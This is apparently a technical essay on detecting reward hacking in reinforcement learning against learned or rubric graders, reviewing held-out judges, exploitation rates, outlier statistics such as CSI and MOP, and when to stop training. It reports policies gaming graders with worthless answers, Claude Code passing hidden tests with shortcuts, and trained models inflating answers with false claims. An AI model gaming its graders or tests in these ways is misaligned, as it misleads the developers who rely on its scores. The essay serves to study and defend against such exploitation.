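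Holding out a small open-weight model has a drawback for a developer whose training grader is a frontier model. The small models were right only 66% of the time, so much of their independence comes with errors of their own. The figure for frontier models may also be too high, because when a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. For judges that are right over 90% of the time, a few bad labels could account for many of the apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely affected their main estimate, but that estimate came from the less accurate open-weight judges.

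Changing the type of judge may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the language models it tested repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a different type of automated judge.

All these correlations come from fixed sets of questions and responses, and none of the responses came from a policy trained against the judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested known exploits by giving judges worthless answers to mathematics problems. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of the problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted them on 69% and 86%. If a developer trained a policy against one of these judges and held out the other, both scores could rise sharply while the policy stopped solving problems. A much smaller judge, xVerify-0.5B-I,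 accepted each answer on at most 0.4% of the problems and would have exposed the exploit at once.

Ordinary accuracy would have been a poor guide to this choice, because the six judges that Lyu and colleagues measured on the policy's own answers all had balanced accuracies between 93% and 99%.

Developers can reduce the effect of a judge's fixed biases by tracking changes in its score instead of the score's level. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes runs in which a stronger judge from another family scores the policy every 20 steps alongside the training judge. The paper treats a growing divergence between the two scores as the sign of exploitation, arguing that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove it. That holds for a bias that adds the same amount to every response. But a fixed bias toward lists raises the average score more as the policy writes more lists. If both judges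 share that bias, their scores rise together and the divergence does not reveal the problem.

### Human comparisons and verified answers

Fresh human comparisons can expose errors that all automated graders share. Bai and colleagues describe crowdworker comparisons of saved checkpoints as a rigorous test of robustness, but they also call further data collection slow and expensive. Scoring 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts each would take 10,000 judgements, so most developers have to reserve human comparisons for a few important checkpoints. Even a well-organised operation adds delay, as at Anthropic, which collected fresh feedback and updated its models roughly once a week.

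Fresh labels are less independent if they come from the same people who labelled the grader's training data. Those labellers may still prefer the confident closing sentence that they taught the grader to reward, and a trained policy may have become better at persuading them. Specialists with reference material and more time per response are a better check, but they cost more. Lambert suggests learning from what users do, such as asking for another answer or closing the tab. This data is cheap to collect, but only for policies that people are already using.

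Tasks with verified answers are the most independent option because style doesn't affect whether an answer matches the key. Developers can let the training grader supply the rewards on such tasks and use the key only for measurement. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this for policies that operate computer software. A learned grader supplies the rewards, and a program checks each completed task without affecting them. Over 75 training steps with a grader called CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points as measured by the grader but only 5.1 as measured by the program. With the paper's own grader, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

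With an answer key, developers can also track whether the training grader is getting worse. Accuracy alone can be misleading because a grader that approves everything becomes more accurate as the policy gets more answers right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the grader's verdicts distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper treats a fall in this coefficient during training as exploitation.

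Whether a policy learns to exploit a grader can depend on how hard the problems are. Lyu and colleagues ran each combination of grader and starting policy on both easy and hard problems. The policy learned an exploit on the hard problems in seven of 12 comparisons, and on the easy problems in none. Under GRPO, an exploit on a hard problem may be the only response in its group to earn a reward, which makes its advantage about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem. A developer who uses only easy problems could therefore conclude that a vulnerable grader is safe.

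Even verified tasks can have loopholes. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, includes held-out tests that the model can't see, but in three cases Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. The larger limitation is that verified tasks cover only part of what a policy does. A policy can keep all its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions while its medical advice becomes longer, vaguer and less useful.

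### Testing a held-out grader before the run

Most developers will use a learned grader at every checkpoint and have people check only occasionally. They should first test whether the grader's scores still match human ratings on heavily optimised responses, because its accuracy on ordinary responses is only weak evidence of this.

The closest published test is an audit of training graders by Lyu and colleagues. For each known flaw, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first flaw the policy exploited was the one with the highest product. Ranking the flaws by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right one in six of those runs. However, they used a small policy, planted the flaws in its fine-tuning data and checked the results against answer keys.

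A test for held-out graders needs human judgements and flaws that a policy has found for itself. The following procedure is a proposal, untested as a whole:

1. Train a small pilot policy against the training grader, without a KL penalty, until well after the main run is likely to stop. Best-of-n with a large n is a cheaper substitute, but it explores less.
2. For each of several hundred new prompts, pair a response from an early checkpoint with one from the last. Include hard prompts.
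3. Ask people who did not label the training data to choose the better response in each pair, without knowing which is which. Give them time and reference material, and have several people judge each pair.
4. Have each candidate grader judge the same pairs in both orders. Measure its agreement with people separately for the pairs in which they prefer the early response and those in which they prefer the late one.
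5. Choose a grader whose overall preference between early and late matches the human one, then confirm the choice on fresh pairs, since the best of several candidates may have been lucky.

The separate measurements matter because an average can hide a one-sided error. In a hypothetical example, the training grader ranks the late response higher in all 300 pairs, while people prefer it in only 120.

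| Judge | Agreement where people prefer late (120 pairs) | Agreement where people prefer early (180 pairs) | Share of all pairs in which it prefers late |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 40% |
| Grader A | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Grader B | 70% | 70% | 46% |

Grader A recognises real improvements more reliably, but it also accepts most of the exploits, so its scores would show the policy improving. Grader B makes many mistakes in both directions, which make the measured decline smaller but don't hide it, so B is the better choice for deciding when to stop. With 180 pairs, the standard error of A's 30% is 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two graders apart. With 20 pairs, it would be about 10 points.

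If every candidate resembles A, the developer needs a different kind of grader or a larger budget for human comparisons. Even if a candidate passes the test, the main policy may find exploits that the pilot missed. In several of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit became more common than the first after the judge proved more likely to accept it. Developers should repeat the human comparison on a small sample from the main run, especially when both graders' scores rise suddenly.

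## A worked case: medical and science answers graded by rubric

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published measurements of four training runs. These would give a developer conflicting evidence about which checkpoint to choose. In one run, three frontier models strongly preferred the final policy to the untrained one when they applied the training rubric, but preferred the untrained policy when they judged without it.

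### The four runs

Every run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of about 110,000 automatically generated rubrics. In each field, one run had a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other had a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The other training settings were identical.

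Every 25 steps, the researchers tested the policy on a fixed set of 300 unseen prompts. The training grader and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the responses using the same rubrics. The panel's score, or panel reward, credits a criterion only if all three members mark it as met.

On the untrained model's responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority verdict on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. When it disagreed, it was usually too generous. In science, it gave credit against the panel's verdict on 20% of all criteria and withheld credit against the verdict on 4%.

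The panel is only a stand-in for expert judgement. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 75, and the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80. The panel is a better judge than the weak grader but apparently no better than the strong one, so its agreement with the strong grader adds little assurance. The labelled answers also came from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against a grader.

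### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues look at newly credited criteria, which the training grader accepts at one checkpoint but rejected at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

Suppose a prompt asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. The rubric and verdicts below are invented.

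| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, step 100 | Training grader, step 125 | Panel members accepting, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against the combination | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Explains how each drug raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Lists three warning signs of bleeding | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 |
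| Names a safer painkiller and its maximum dose | 5 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the whole panel rejects one with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 40%. The warning signs criterion doesn't count as an error because one panel member accepted it, which makes the measure conservative. The proxy reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.75. If the panel accepted only the first criterion at step 100, the panel reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.40.

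Pooled over all test prompts, the exploitation rate under the weak grader rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With the weak medical grader, the rate for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

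A high exploitation rate is still a poor reason to stop training. In science, the panel rejected most of the newly credited rubric weight from the first measurement onwards, yet panel reward rose for about 250 steps. The 32-billion-parameter policy reached its highest panel reward at its final checkpoint, even though its exploitation rate had climbed.

The exploitation rate can also rise partly because the policy is learning less. Some criteria switch between met and not met because the sampled response changes from one checkpoint to the next. When real progress slows, these borderline cases make up a larger share of the new credits, and a lenient grader is likely to get many of them wrong.

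Mahmoud and colleagues had language models classify 53,447 of the mistaken credits. In 36% of them, the training grader accepted only part of a criterion with several parts, as it would in the example if the response explained the bleeding risk of only one drug. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related claim or topic in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders. A developer who used the strong grader as a held-out check on the weak one would have had a more accurate judge with similar weaknesses.

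### Where the scores peaked

The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early. Under the weak grader, the panel and HealthBench scores did give a reason to stop early. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the researchers used GPT-4.1 to grade 1,000 of them. The panel columns below are for the weak-grader runs, and both HealthBench columns are for medicine.

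| Step | Panel reward, medicine | Panel reward, science | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.343 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

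Under the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from the scores in their table is 19%. Under the strong grader, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed close to its peak.

Stopping at the best checkpoint would have gained little by the panel's measure. Between the peak and step 450, panel reward fell by 0.019 in medicine and 0.005 in science, or 15% and 9% of the earlier gains, so the late checkpoints still scored well above the untrained model.

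The researchers trained each configuration only once. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not chance differences between training runs, so they can't show how far the peak would move with another random seed. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) partially replicated the result in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. They trained the same model with the same weak grader as a baseline for another method, and GPT-5.4 scored the checkpoints using the rubrics. The scores again peaked before the end of training, then fell by 1.3 percentage points in medicine and 2.7 in science. These were also single runs, by a team that overlaps with the first.

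Step 200 is not a general limit, since exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 when *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added known biases to a grader.

### The self-internalisation gap

The panel is expensive to run, since it takes 900 calls to frontier models to grade 300 responses. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure that needs no grader. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's own prompt and sample responses. They then compare how probable each response is with the rubric and without it. If a response $y$ has $|y|$ tokens, the self-internalisation gap is

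$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right].$$

The average covers 300 prompts with 10 responses each. It is at most zero in expectation, and its negative is a length-adjusted KL divergence. Suppose the tokens of a response have an average log-probability of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is only 67% as probable without the rubric. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.6 and leaves the average with it unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1 and a typical token becomes 90% as probable without the rubric as with it.

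This is informative because the untrained policy can already meet most of the criteria when it is shown them. In medicine, its panel reward was 0.25 when given only the prompt and 0.75 when also given the rubric. Successful training makes the better responses more likely without the rubric, which moves the gap towards zero. Learning to satisfy a lenient grader doesn't necessarily do this.

In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and panel reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under both weak graders, the gap came closest to zero partway through and then levelled off or widened. Under both strong graders, it kept shrinking until the end. In every run, the checkpoint where the gap was closest to zero was within 100 steps of the one with the highest panel reward.

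The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any quantity that rises quickly and then flattens would also correlate strongly with panel reward. For example, the curve $1-e^{-t/100}$, where $t$ is the training step, never falls and so can't indicate when to stop, but its correlation with panel reward in the weak-grader medical run is 0.98 across the ten checkpoints that Mahmoud and colleagues tabulate.

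The quality a developer would lose by following the gap is better evidence. In the weak-grader medical runs with policies of three sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for the checkpoint with the highest training score. (The tabulated scores suggest these are percentage points.) For the seven-billion-parameter policy, the smallest gap and the highest panel reward both came at step 250. The exact match means little, since panel reward was almost identical at step 350, but stopping anywhere on that plateau would have been good by the panel's standard.

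The gap could also shrink because the responses written with the rubric got worse until they resembled the ordinary ones. This is unlikely, because the panel's scores for the rubric-informed responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. However, the panel used the same rubrics to score them. The gap measures progress towards the responses that the policy writes when it knows the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric has the wrong criteria.

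### Judging without the rubric

In the strong-grader medical run, the best checkpoint was near the end according to the panel, the gap and the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the last checkpoint with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when not. The counts in the appendix, which exclude ties, give 86.3% and 82.2% of 432 prompts. On 304 of those prompts, the majority chose the trained policy when given the rubric and the untrained model when not.

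The models also rated each response from 1 to 7. The trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02. Its average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The panel could not reveal this while it used the rubric. It corrected the training grader's mistakes in applying the criteria, but it also missed everything the criteria left out. These omissions are part of the residual gap between proxy and quality.

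In this case the omissions mostly concerned what a response should avoid. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Even if the trained policy had failed every criterion in the second group, its total score would have risen by about 9 percentage points.

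The models that judged without the rubric had instructions that favoured short, accurate responses. They had to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions may explain some of the reversal. No people compared the responses, so the experiment doesn't establish that patients or doctors would prefer the untrained model.

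The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench prompts. The models preferred the untrained policy on 57% of the prompts without ties, and its overall rating was only 0.24 higher. But the trained policy's HealthBench score had risen by almost half. HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to criteria that reward content, so it shares much of the training rubric's imbalance. The score's rise under the strong grader was therefore poor evidence that the responses were better overall, though its fall under the weak grader was a useful warning.

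The untrained models also won in the other three runs. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The strong grader made the declines smaller, but even the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model it started from.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, but their evidence is correlational. When they compared checkpoints on the same prompts, meeting more of the criteria that reward content correlated with making more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not with the proportion of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). This fits a policy that adds material without checking it, but it doesn't show that the criteria made each claim less reliable. A direct test would be to change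 the rubric weights and retrain, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Whether an earlier checkpoint would have helped

Early stopping could have prevented the decline only if some earlier checkpoint beat the untrained model when judged without the rubric. The only rubric-free results for earlier checkpoints are in a graph of GPT-5.4's preferences on separate dimensions. According to its caption, the advantage in completeness persisted, while factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety fell below parity in every run. The text and tables don't include an overall win rate for any earlier checkpoint, so the published results don't establish that there was a good place to stop.

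The later experiment by Rezaei and colleagues suggests that some of the damage came early. They used GPT-5.4 to extract the medical claims from responses to 300 HealthBench prompts and then to judge whether each claim was true. These are the results for the policy trained with the weak grader:

| Step | True claims per response | False claims per response | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
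| 0 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| 100 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 40.1% |
| 200 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 42.7% |
| 300 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 43.8% |
| 450 | 21.1 | 17.3 | 45.1% |

About two thirds of the rise in the false share occurred in the first 100 steps, when panel reward in the similar run by Mahmoud and colleagues was still climbing fast. More than four fifths of the rise had occurred by step 200, near the best checkpoint by both HealthBench and the panel. Stopping there would have avoided only a small part of the loss in accuracy.

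This audit probably overstates how many claims are false, since GPT-5.4 relied on its own knowledge and counted oversimplified or outdated statements as false. The trend is more informative, though it comes from one run with the weak grader. The responses also contained more true claims, so a reader who values coverage might still prefer the checkpoint from step 100 to the untrained model.

To find out, a developer would have to ask judges who haven't seen the rubric to compare the early checkpoints with the untrained model. The comparisons should begin well before step 100, because the audit has no measurements between the start and that step. If the untrained model wins every time, changing the stopping point won't help, and the developer has to change the rubric.

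## Warning signs that need no second grader

Outside judges are too slow and expensive to use at every checkpoint. Between their checks, a developer can watch measurements taken from the training grader or the policy itself, such as KL divergence and the self-internalisation gap. Other measurements detect responses unlike those of the starting policy, scores for which the grader has little evidence, or changes in the text such as greater length.

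### Outliers in a compressed reward model

An ordinary reward model converts a language model's last internal vector, which contains thousands of numbers, directly into a score. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first compresses the vector into a short list of numbers, called the latent representation, and computes the score from that list alone. A list of 128 numbers worked best.

For each latent number, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, then draws a value from the normal distribution they define. Training minimises the usual preference loss plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between that distribution and a standard normal one. For a single latent number, the divergence is

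$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

A latent number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response is pure noise and incurs no penalty. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 carries information about the response and incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss at the best setting, $\beta=0.1$. The model therefore keeps information only if it improves predictions of the labellers' choices enough to outweigh the penalty. This information bottleneck can filter out irrelevant details, but it keeps any feature that predicts the labels well, including a confident closing sentence that most labellers overrate.

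Miao and colleagues tested whether exploits stand out in InfoRM's latent space. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model and passed its responses through InfoRM. GPT-4 marked a response as over-optimised if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. Most of the marked responses lay far from the starting policy's responses in that space, and the pattern held on 16 datasets. The evidence consists of scatter plots, without rates of false alarms or misses.

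In the ordinary reward model's internal space, outliers did not reliably indicate over-optimisation. The researchers attribute the difference to the bottleneck, but in one of their checks the marked responses still stood out at $\beta=0.0001$, where the penalty almost vanishes. The smaller number of dimensions may therefore matter as much as the penalty.

In these runs, the ordinary reward model supplied the rewards, so InfoRM was a second model. A developer can avoid the extra model by using InfoRM as the training grader. A developer who trains against a rubric judge would have to build a separate InfoRM and collect preference labels for it.

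### The Cluster Separation Index

Miao and colleagues turned the outliers into a number, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). They group the policy's responses into clusters in the latent space, find the centre of each cluster, and measure the distance $d_i$ from that centre to the nearest response by the starting policy. If cluster $C_i$ contains $|C_i|$ responses, then

$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_i |C_i|\,d_i .$$

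If 100 responses form one cluster whose centre is 0.5 units from the nearest starting response, the index is 100 × 0.5 = 50. If ten of them later move to a new cluster 8 units away, the index rises to (90 × 0.5) + (10 × 8) = 125.

In a run on requests for help, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared in the latent space at the same time, so the index works as an outlier detector. This doesn't show that quality also began to fall then, and the researchers acknowledge that their monitoring has some delay.

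The index can also miss an exploit that the starting policy already used occasionally. If training raises the share of needless refusals from 1% to 60% of responses, the new cluster of refusals may lie close to the old one, so the index would hardly move. This matters because the policies that Lyu and colleagues studied first learned flaws that they already produced and that the judge often accepted.

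For early stopping, Miao and colleagues propose comparing each change in the index with the average of all earlier changes:

$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{|\mathrm{CSI}_t-\mathrm{CSI}_{t-1}|}{\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}|\mathrm{CSI}_i-\mathrm{CSI}_{i-1}|}.$$

Training stops when the ratio $\varepsilon_t$ exceeds 10. If the first four changes are 2, 1, 2 and 1, a change of 18 gives a ratio of 12 and ends the run.

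The paper describes this rule but doesn't test it, and simple cases show that it can stop training too early or too late. If the first change is 0.1 and the second is 1.5, the ratio is 15 and training stops at the second evaluation. If the changes double each time, starting from 1, the rule doesn't trigger until the eleventh evaluation, when the index has risen by 2,047, and a steady rise never triggers it.

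### MOP and its early-stopping experiment

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., October 2025) introduced a different statistic, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which is the share of the policy's responses that a significance test flags as outliers in InfoRM's latent space.

The test starts from the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the starting policy's latent representations. For a new response with representation $s$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

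$$d^2=(s-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-m).$$

This distance counts a deviation as large if the starting responses varied little in that direction. Suppose there are two dimensions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A response 2 units from the mean in the first direction has $d^2=1$, while one only 0.5 units away in the second has $d^2=25$. If the starting representations are normally distributed, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. These two responses have p-values of 0.61 and 0.000004. MOP is the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, so it should be about 1% before training.

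The test is very sensitive to small changes when there are many dimensions. If training widened the spread of responses by only 10% in each of 128 independent dimensions, MOP would rise from 1% to about 24%, whether or not any response got worse. Miao and colleagues transform the representations before applying the test, so their values may behave differently, but a MOP of 24% doesn't mean that 24% of responses are bad.

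They tested MOP on four policies of seven or eight billion parameters and 15 datasets, with GPT-4 again marking the bad responses. When the policies were trained against ordinary reward models, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 also compared the policies at successive stages with their starting points, and the policies' win rates fell late in training. This is better evidence than the 2024 paper's because it includes a measure of overall quality. But the three marking criteria are still narrow, and an answer with several fluent false claims would pass them all.

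The early-stopping experiment used one policy, Llama2-7B, trained against an ordinary reward model. The November 2023 release of GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the starting model on AlpacaFarm, which contains varied instructions, and on Anthropic-Helpful. Stopping with MOP gave a substantially higher win rate than training to the end, and also beat training with a KL penalty. The paper shows the win rates in a bar chart, and its text doesn't give the MOP threshold or the step at which training stopped.

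Comparing MOP with full training is a weak test because these runs deteriorated late, so stopping at an arbitrary earlier step might have helped too. A fairer test would compare MOP with stopping at a step chosen in advance, and include runs that kept improving to the end.

The choice of datasets also favoured MOP over the KL penalty, because the early-stopping experiment left out Anthropic-Harmless. In the paper's main results for Llama2-7B, the policy trained with InfoRM beat the KL-penalised one on 64% of Anthropic-Helpful prompts and lost on 10%. On Anthropic-Harmless, where exploitation was more common, it won on 35% and lost on 28%.

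Miao and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, and MOP stayed low. But once the distance is part of the reward, training pushes the policy to reduce it, so a low MOP is no longer independent evidence that the responses are good.

### The grader's uncertainty

A reward model can assign a high score to a response that its training data hardly covered. If the last stage of the model is linear, a developer can estimate how uncertain that score is without training another grader. Let $h$ be the vector of features that the model extracts from a response and $\theta$ the weights that turn them into a score. The comparisons determine $\theta$ well for features on which the compared responses often differed and badly for the rest. Miao and colleagues derive the lowest score consistent with the comparisons:

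$$\theta^\top h-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top A^{-1}h}.$$

Here $A$ adds up the products of the feature differences over all comparisons, and $B$ sets the level of caution. Suppose the squared differences add up to 10,000 for correctness and 100 for the number of headings. One unit of correctness contributes an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/10{,}000}=0.01$, and one unit of headings contributes 0.1. A score that comes mainly from headings therefore has ten times the uncertainty of one that comes mainly from correctness.

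The derivation also shows that if the compared responses are typical of the starting policy, a response's uncertainty is roughly proportional to its Mahalanobis distance from that policy's responses. A good response will therefore look uncertain if it is unlike those responses.

More labels of the same kind reduce the uncertainty even when every labeller has the same bias, so the uncertainty reflects the label gap but not the residual gap. The usual alternative, disagreement within an ensemble, requires several graders and has a similar limit, because whole ensembles rewarded the five exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

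A developer can have a rubric judge grade the same output several times and count how often the verdict changes. This reveals criteria that the judge applies inconsistently, but not errors that it makes every time.

### Changes inside the policy

A policy's hidden states (its internal vectors) also change during training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states are related to quality, since they were more similar between responses with the same preference label than between responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. Their method, R2M, feeds the last layer's hidden states into the reward model and retrains its scoring stage after each policy update.

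R2M was designed to update the grader, not to warn of exploits. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If an exploit has the highest score, the update trains the grader to favour it. R2M raised the grader's accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, but that is weak evidence about how it scores exploits.

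A developer could still log how far the hidden states move on a fixed set of responses, but the R2M runs suggest that a large movement would be hard to interpret. Policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting points in KL divergence than policies trained with the unchanged reward model, but also had higher win rates.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), from the group behind InfoRM, proposes a more specific internal measure. For each token, it adds up the absolute values of the numbers entering a layer and subtracts the same total for the numbers leaving it:

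$$\Delta E=\lVert h^{\text{in}}\rVert_1-\lVert h^{\text{out}}\rVert_1 .$$

If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (2, −1, 1), the energy loss is 6 − 4 = 2. The developer averages this over the tokens of each response. According to the paper, energy loss in the final layer rises gradually during reinforcement learning, and an excessive rise indicates exploitation.

Since a gradual rise is normal, the measure needs a threshold for "excessive", and the paper's definition doesn't supply one. The values also depend on the scale of the model's internal numbers. Many language models rescale the final layer's output before computing token probabilities, so training could shrink that output, and raise the energy loss, without changing any response. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a false claim loses more energy than a true one.

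### Length, repetition and diversity

Length is the easiest warning sign to compute, and it would have been useful in the medical run where the average response nearly tripled. But length also rises when training goes well. Huang and colleagues report the average length of responses and a win rate adjusted for length. These are results for policies that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and trained with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO:

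| Policy | Change in length | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 15.5% |
| RLOO | +43% | 21.9% |
| RLOO, R2M with its new component untrained | +42% | 15.8% |
| RLOO, full R2M | +31% | 24.8% |

Two of the policies had almost the same increase in output length, but one improved considerably and the other hardly at all. Any length limit strict enough to stop training the second would also have stopped training the first.

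Average response length can also hide a problem when many responses reach the token limit. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal run, the limit capped length and cut off many final answers, so the share of responses that reach the limit is worth logging too. Developers can also compare the scores of similar-length responses from early and late in training. If the proxy reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.70 overall but only to 0.52 at equal length, most of the gain comes with extra text, and someone should check whether that text is useful.

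To detect repetition, a program can count how many five-word sequences occur more than once in a response. It should also count sequences that recur in responses to unrelated prompts. The policy that Stiennon and colleagues pushed to 250 nats reused one template for different posts, which a check within each response could have missed. Harmless repetition can also raise the count, for example when a policy learns to put a standard safety notice on every medical answer.

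Diversity measures how much responses to the same prompt differ. It normally falls as the policy concentrates on high-scoring responses, whether those are correct answers or exploits. A policy can also keep its diversity while stating the same false claim in many ways.

Low diversity can still make further training pointless. Huang and colleagues observed that responses become more alike late in training and that the reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. GRPO divides the differences in score by their standard deviation, so even tiny differences produce full-sized updates. Suppose a rubric judge scores the same response repeatedly, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.20, noise makes up 6% of their variance. If the group's standard deviation falls to 0.055, noise makes up 83%, and most of the update is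 random.

### Which alarms can end a run

Most of these measurements detect any change in the policy, so improvement can trigger them too. Suppose a model that used to guess drug doses learns to show its calculations. Its answers become longer, more alike in form and less like anything in the grader's training data, which might trigger several warnings at once. In the audit by Rezaei and colleagues, early training added true and false claims in similar numbers, and both kinds increase a length count.

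The published tests give little evidence of how often healthy runs cause false alarms. The InfoRM paper reports encouragingly low outlier values for policies that trained successfully against InfoRM, but the same model also measured the outliers. The tests were also small. No policy in the InfoRM or R2M experiments exceeded eight billion parameters, and in 2024 Miao and colleagues listed much larger models as future work. R2M used a more recent reward model, but its experiments didn't test an alarm.

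| Signal | Log by default? | Enough to stop without outside evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are cut off, malformed or stuck in a loop | Yes | Yes, if they become common |
| Spread of scores within a group, compared with the judge's noise | Yes | Yes, if noise dominates in most groups |
| Length, repetition across prompts, diversity | Yes | No, unless the responses ignore the prompt |
| Grader's uncertainty | If the grader makes it cheap to compute | No |
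| CSI or MOP | Only with an InfoRM already available; prefer MOP | No |
| Energy loss or movement of hidden states | No, except for research | No |

Broken responses can justify stopping because the failure is visible in the text. In the legal run, a simple format check would have caught it. Noisy scores justify stopping because more training against them is unlikely to improve the policy, though it may still be good. A KL limit fixed before the run can also end it as a precaution, even if no fault has been diagnosed.

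After any other alarm, the developer should do the next outside comparison early. They can pause the run, save the checkpoint and ask people or independent judges to compare its responses with those of a checkpoint from before the alarm. The sample should include both flagged and ordinary responses, since a policy can get worse in ways that the alarm doesn't measure.

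## Deciding to stop from a noisy curve

When an alarm prompts an outside comparison, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has got worse. Suppose a held-out grader compares the policy with its starting point on 300 prompts and prefers the policy's response on about half of them. The standard error of that win rate, which is its typical distance from the value that unlimited prompts would give, is

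$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{300}}=0.029,$$

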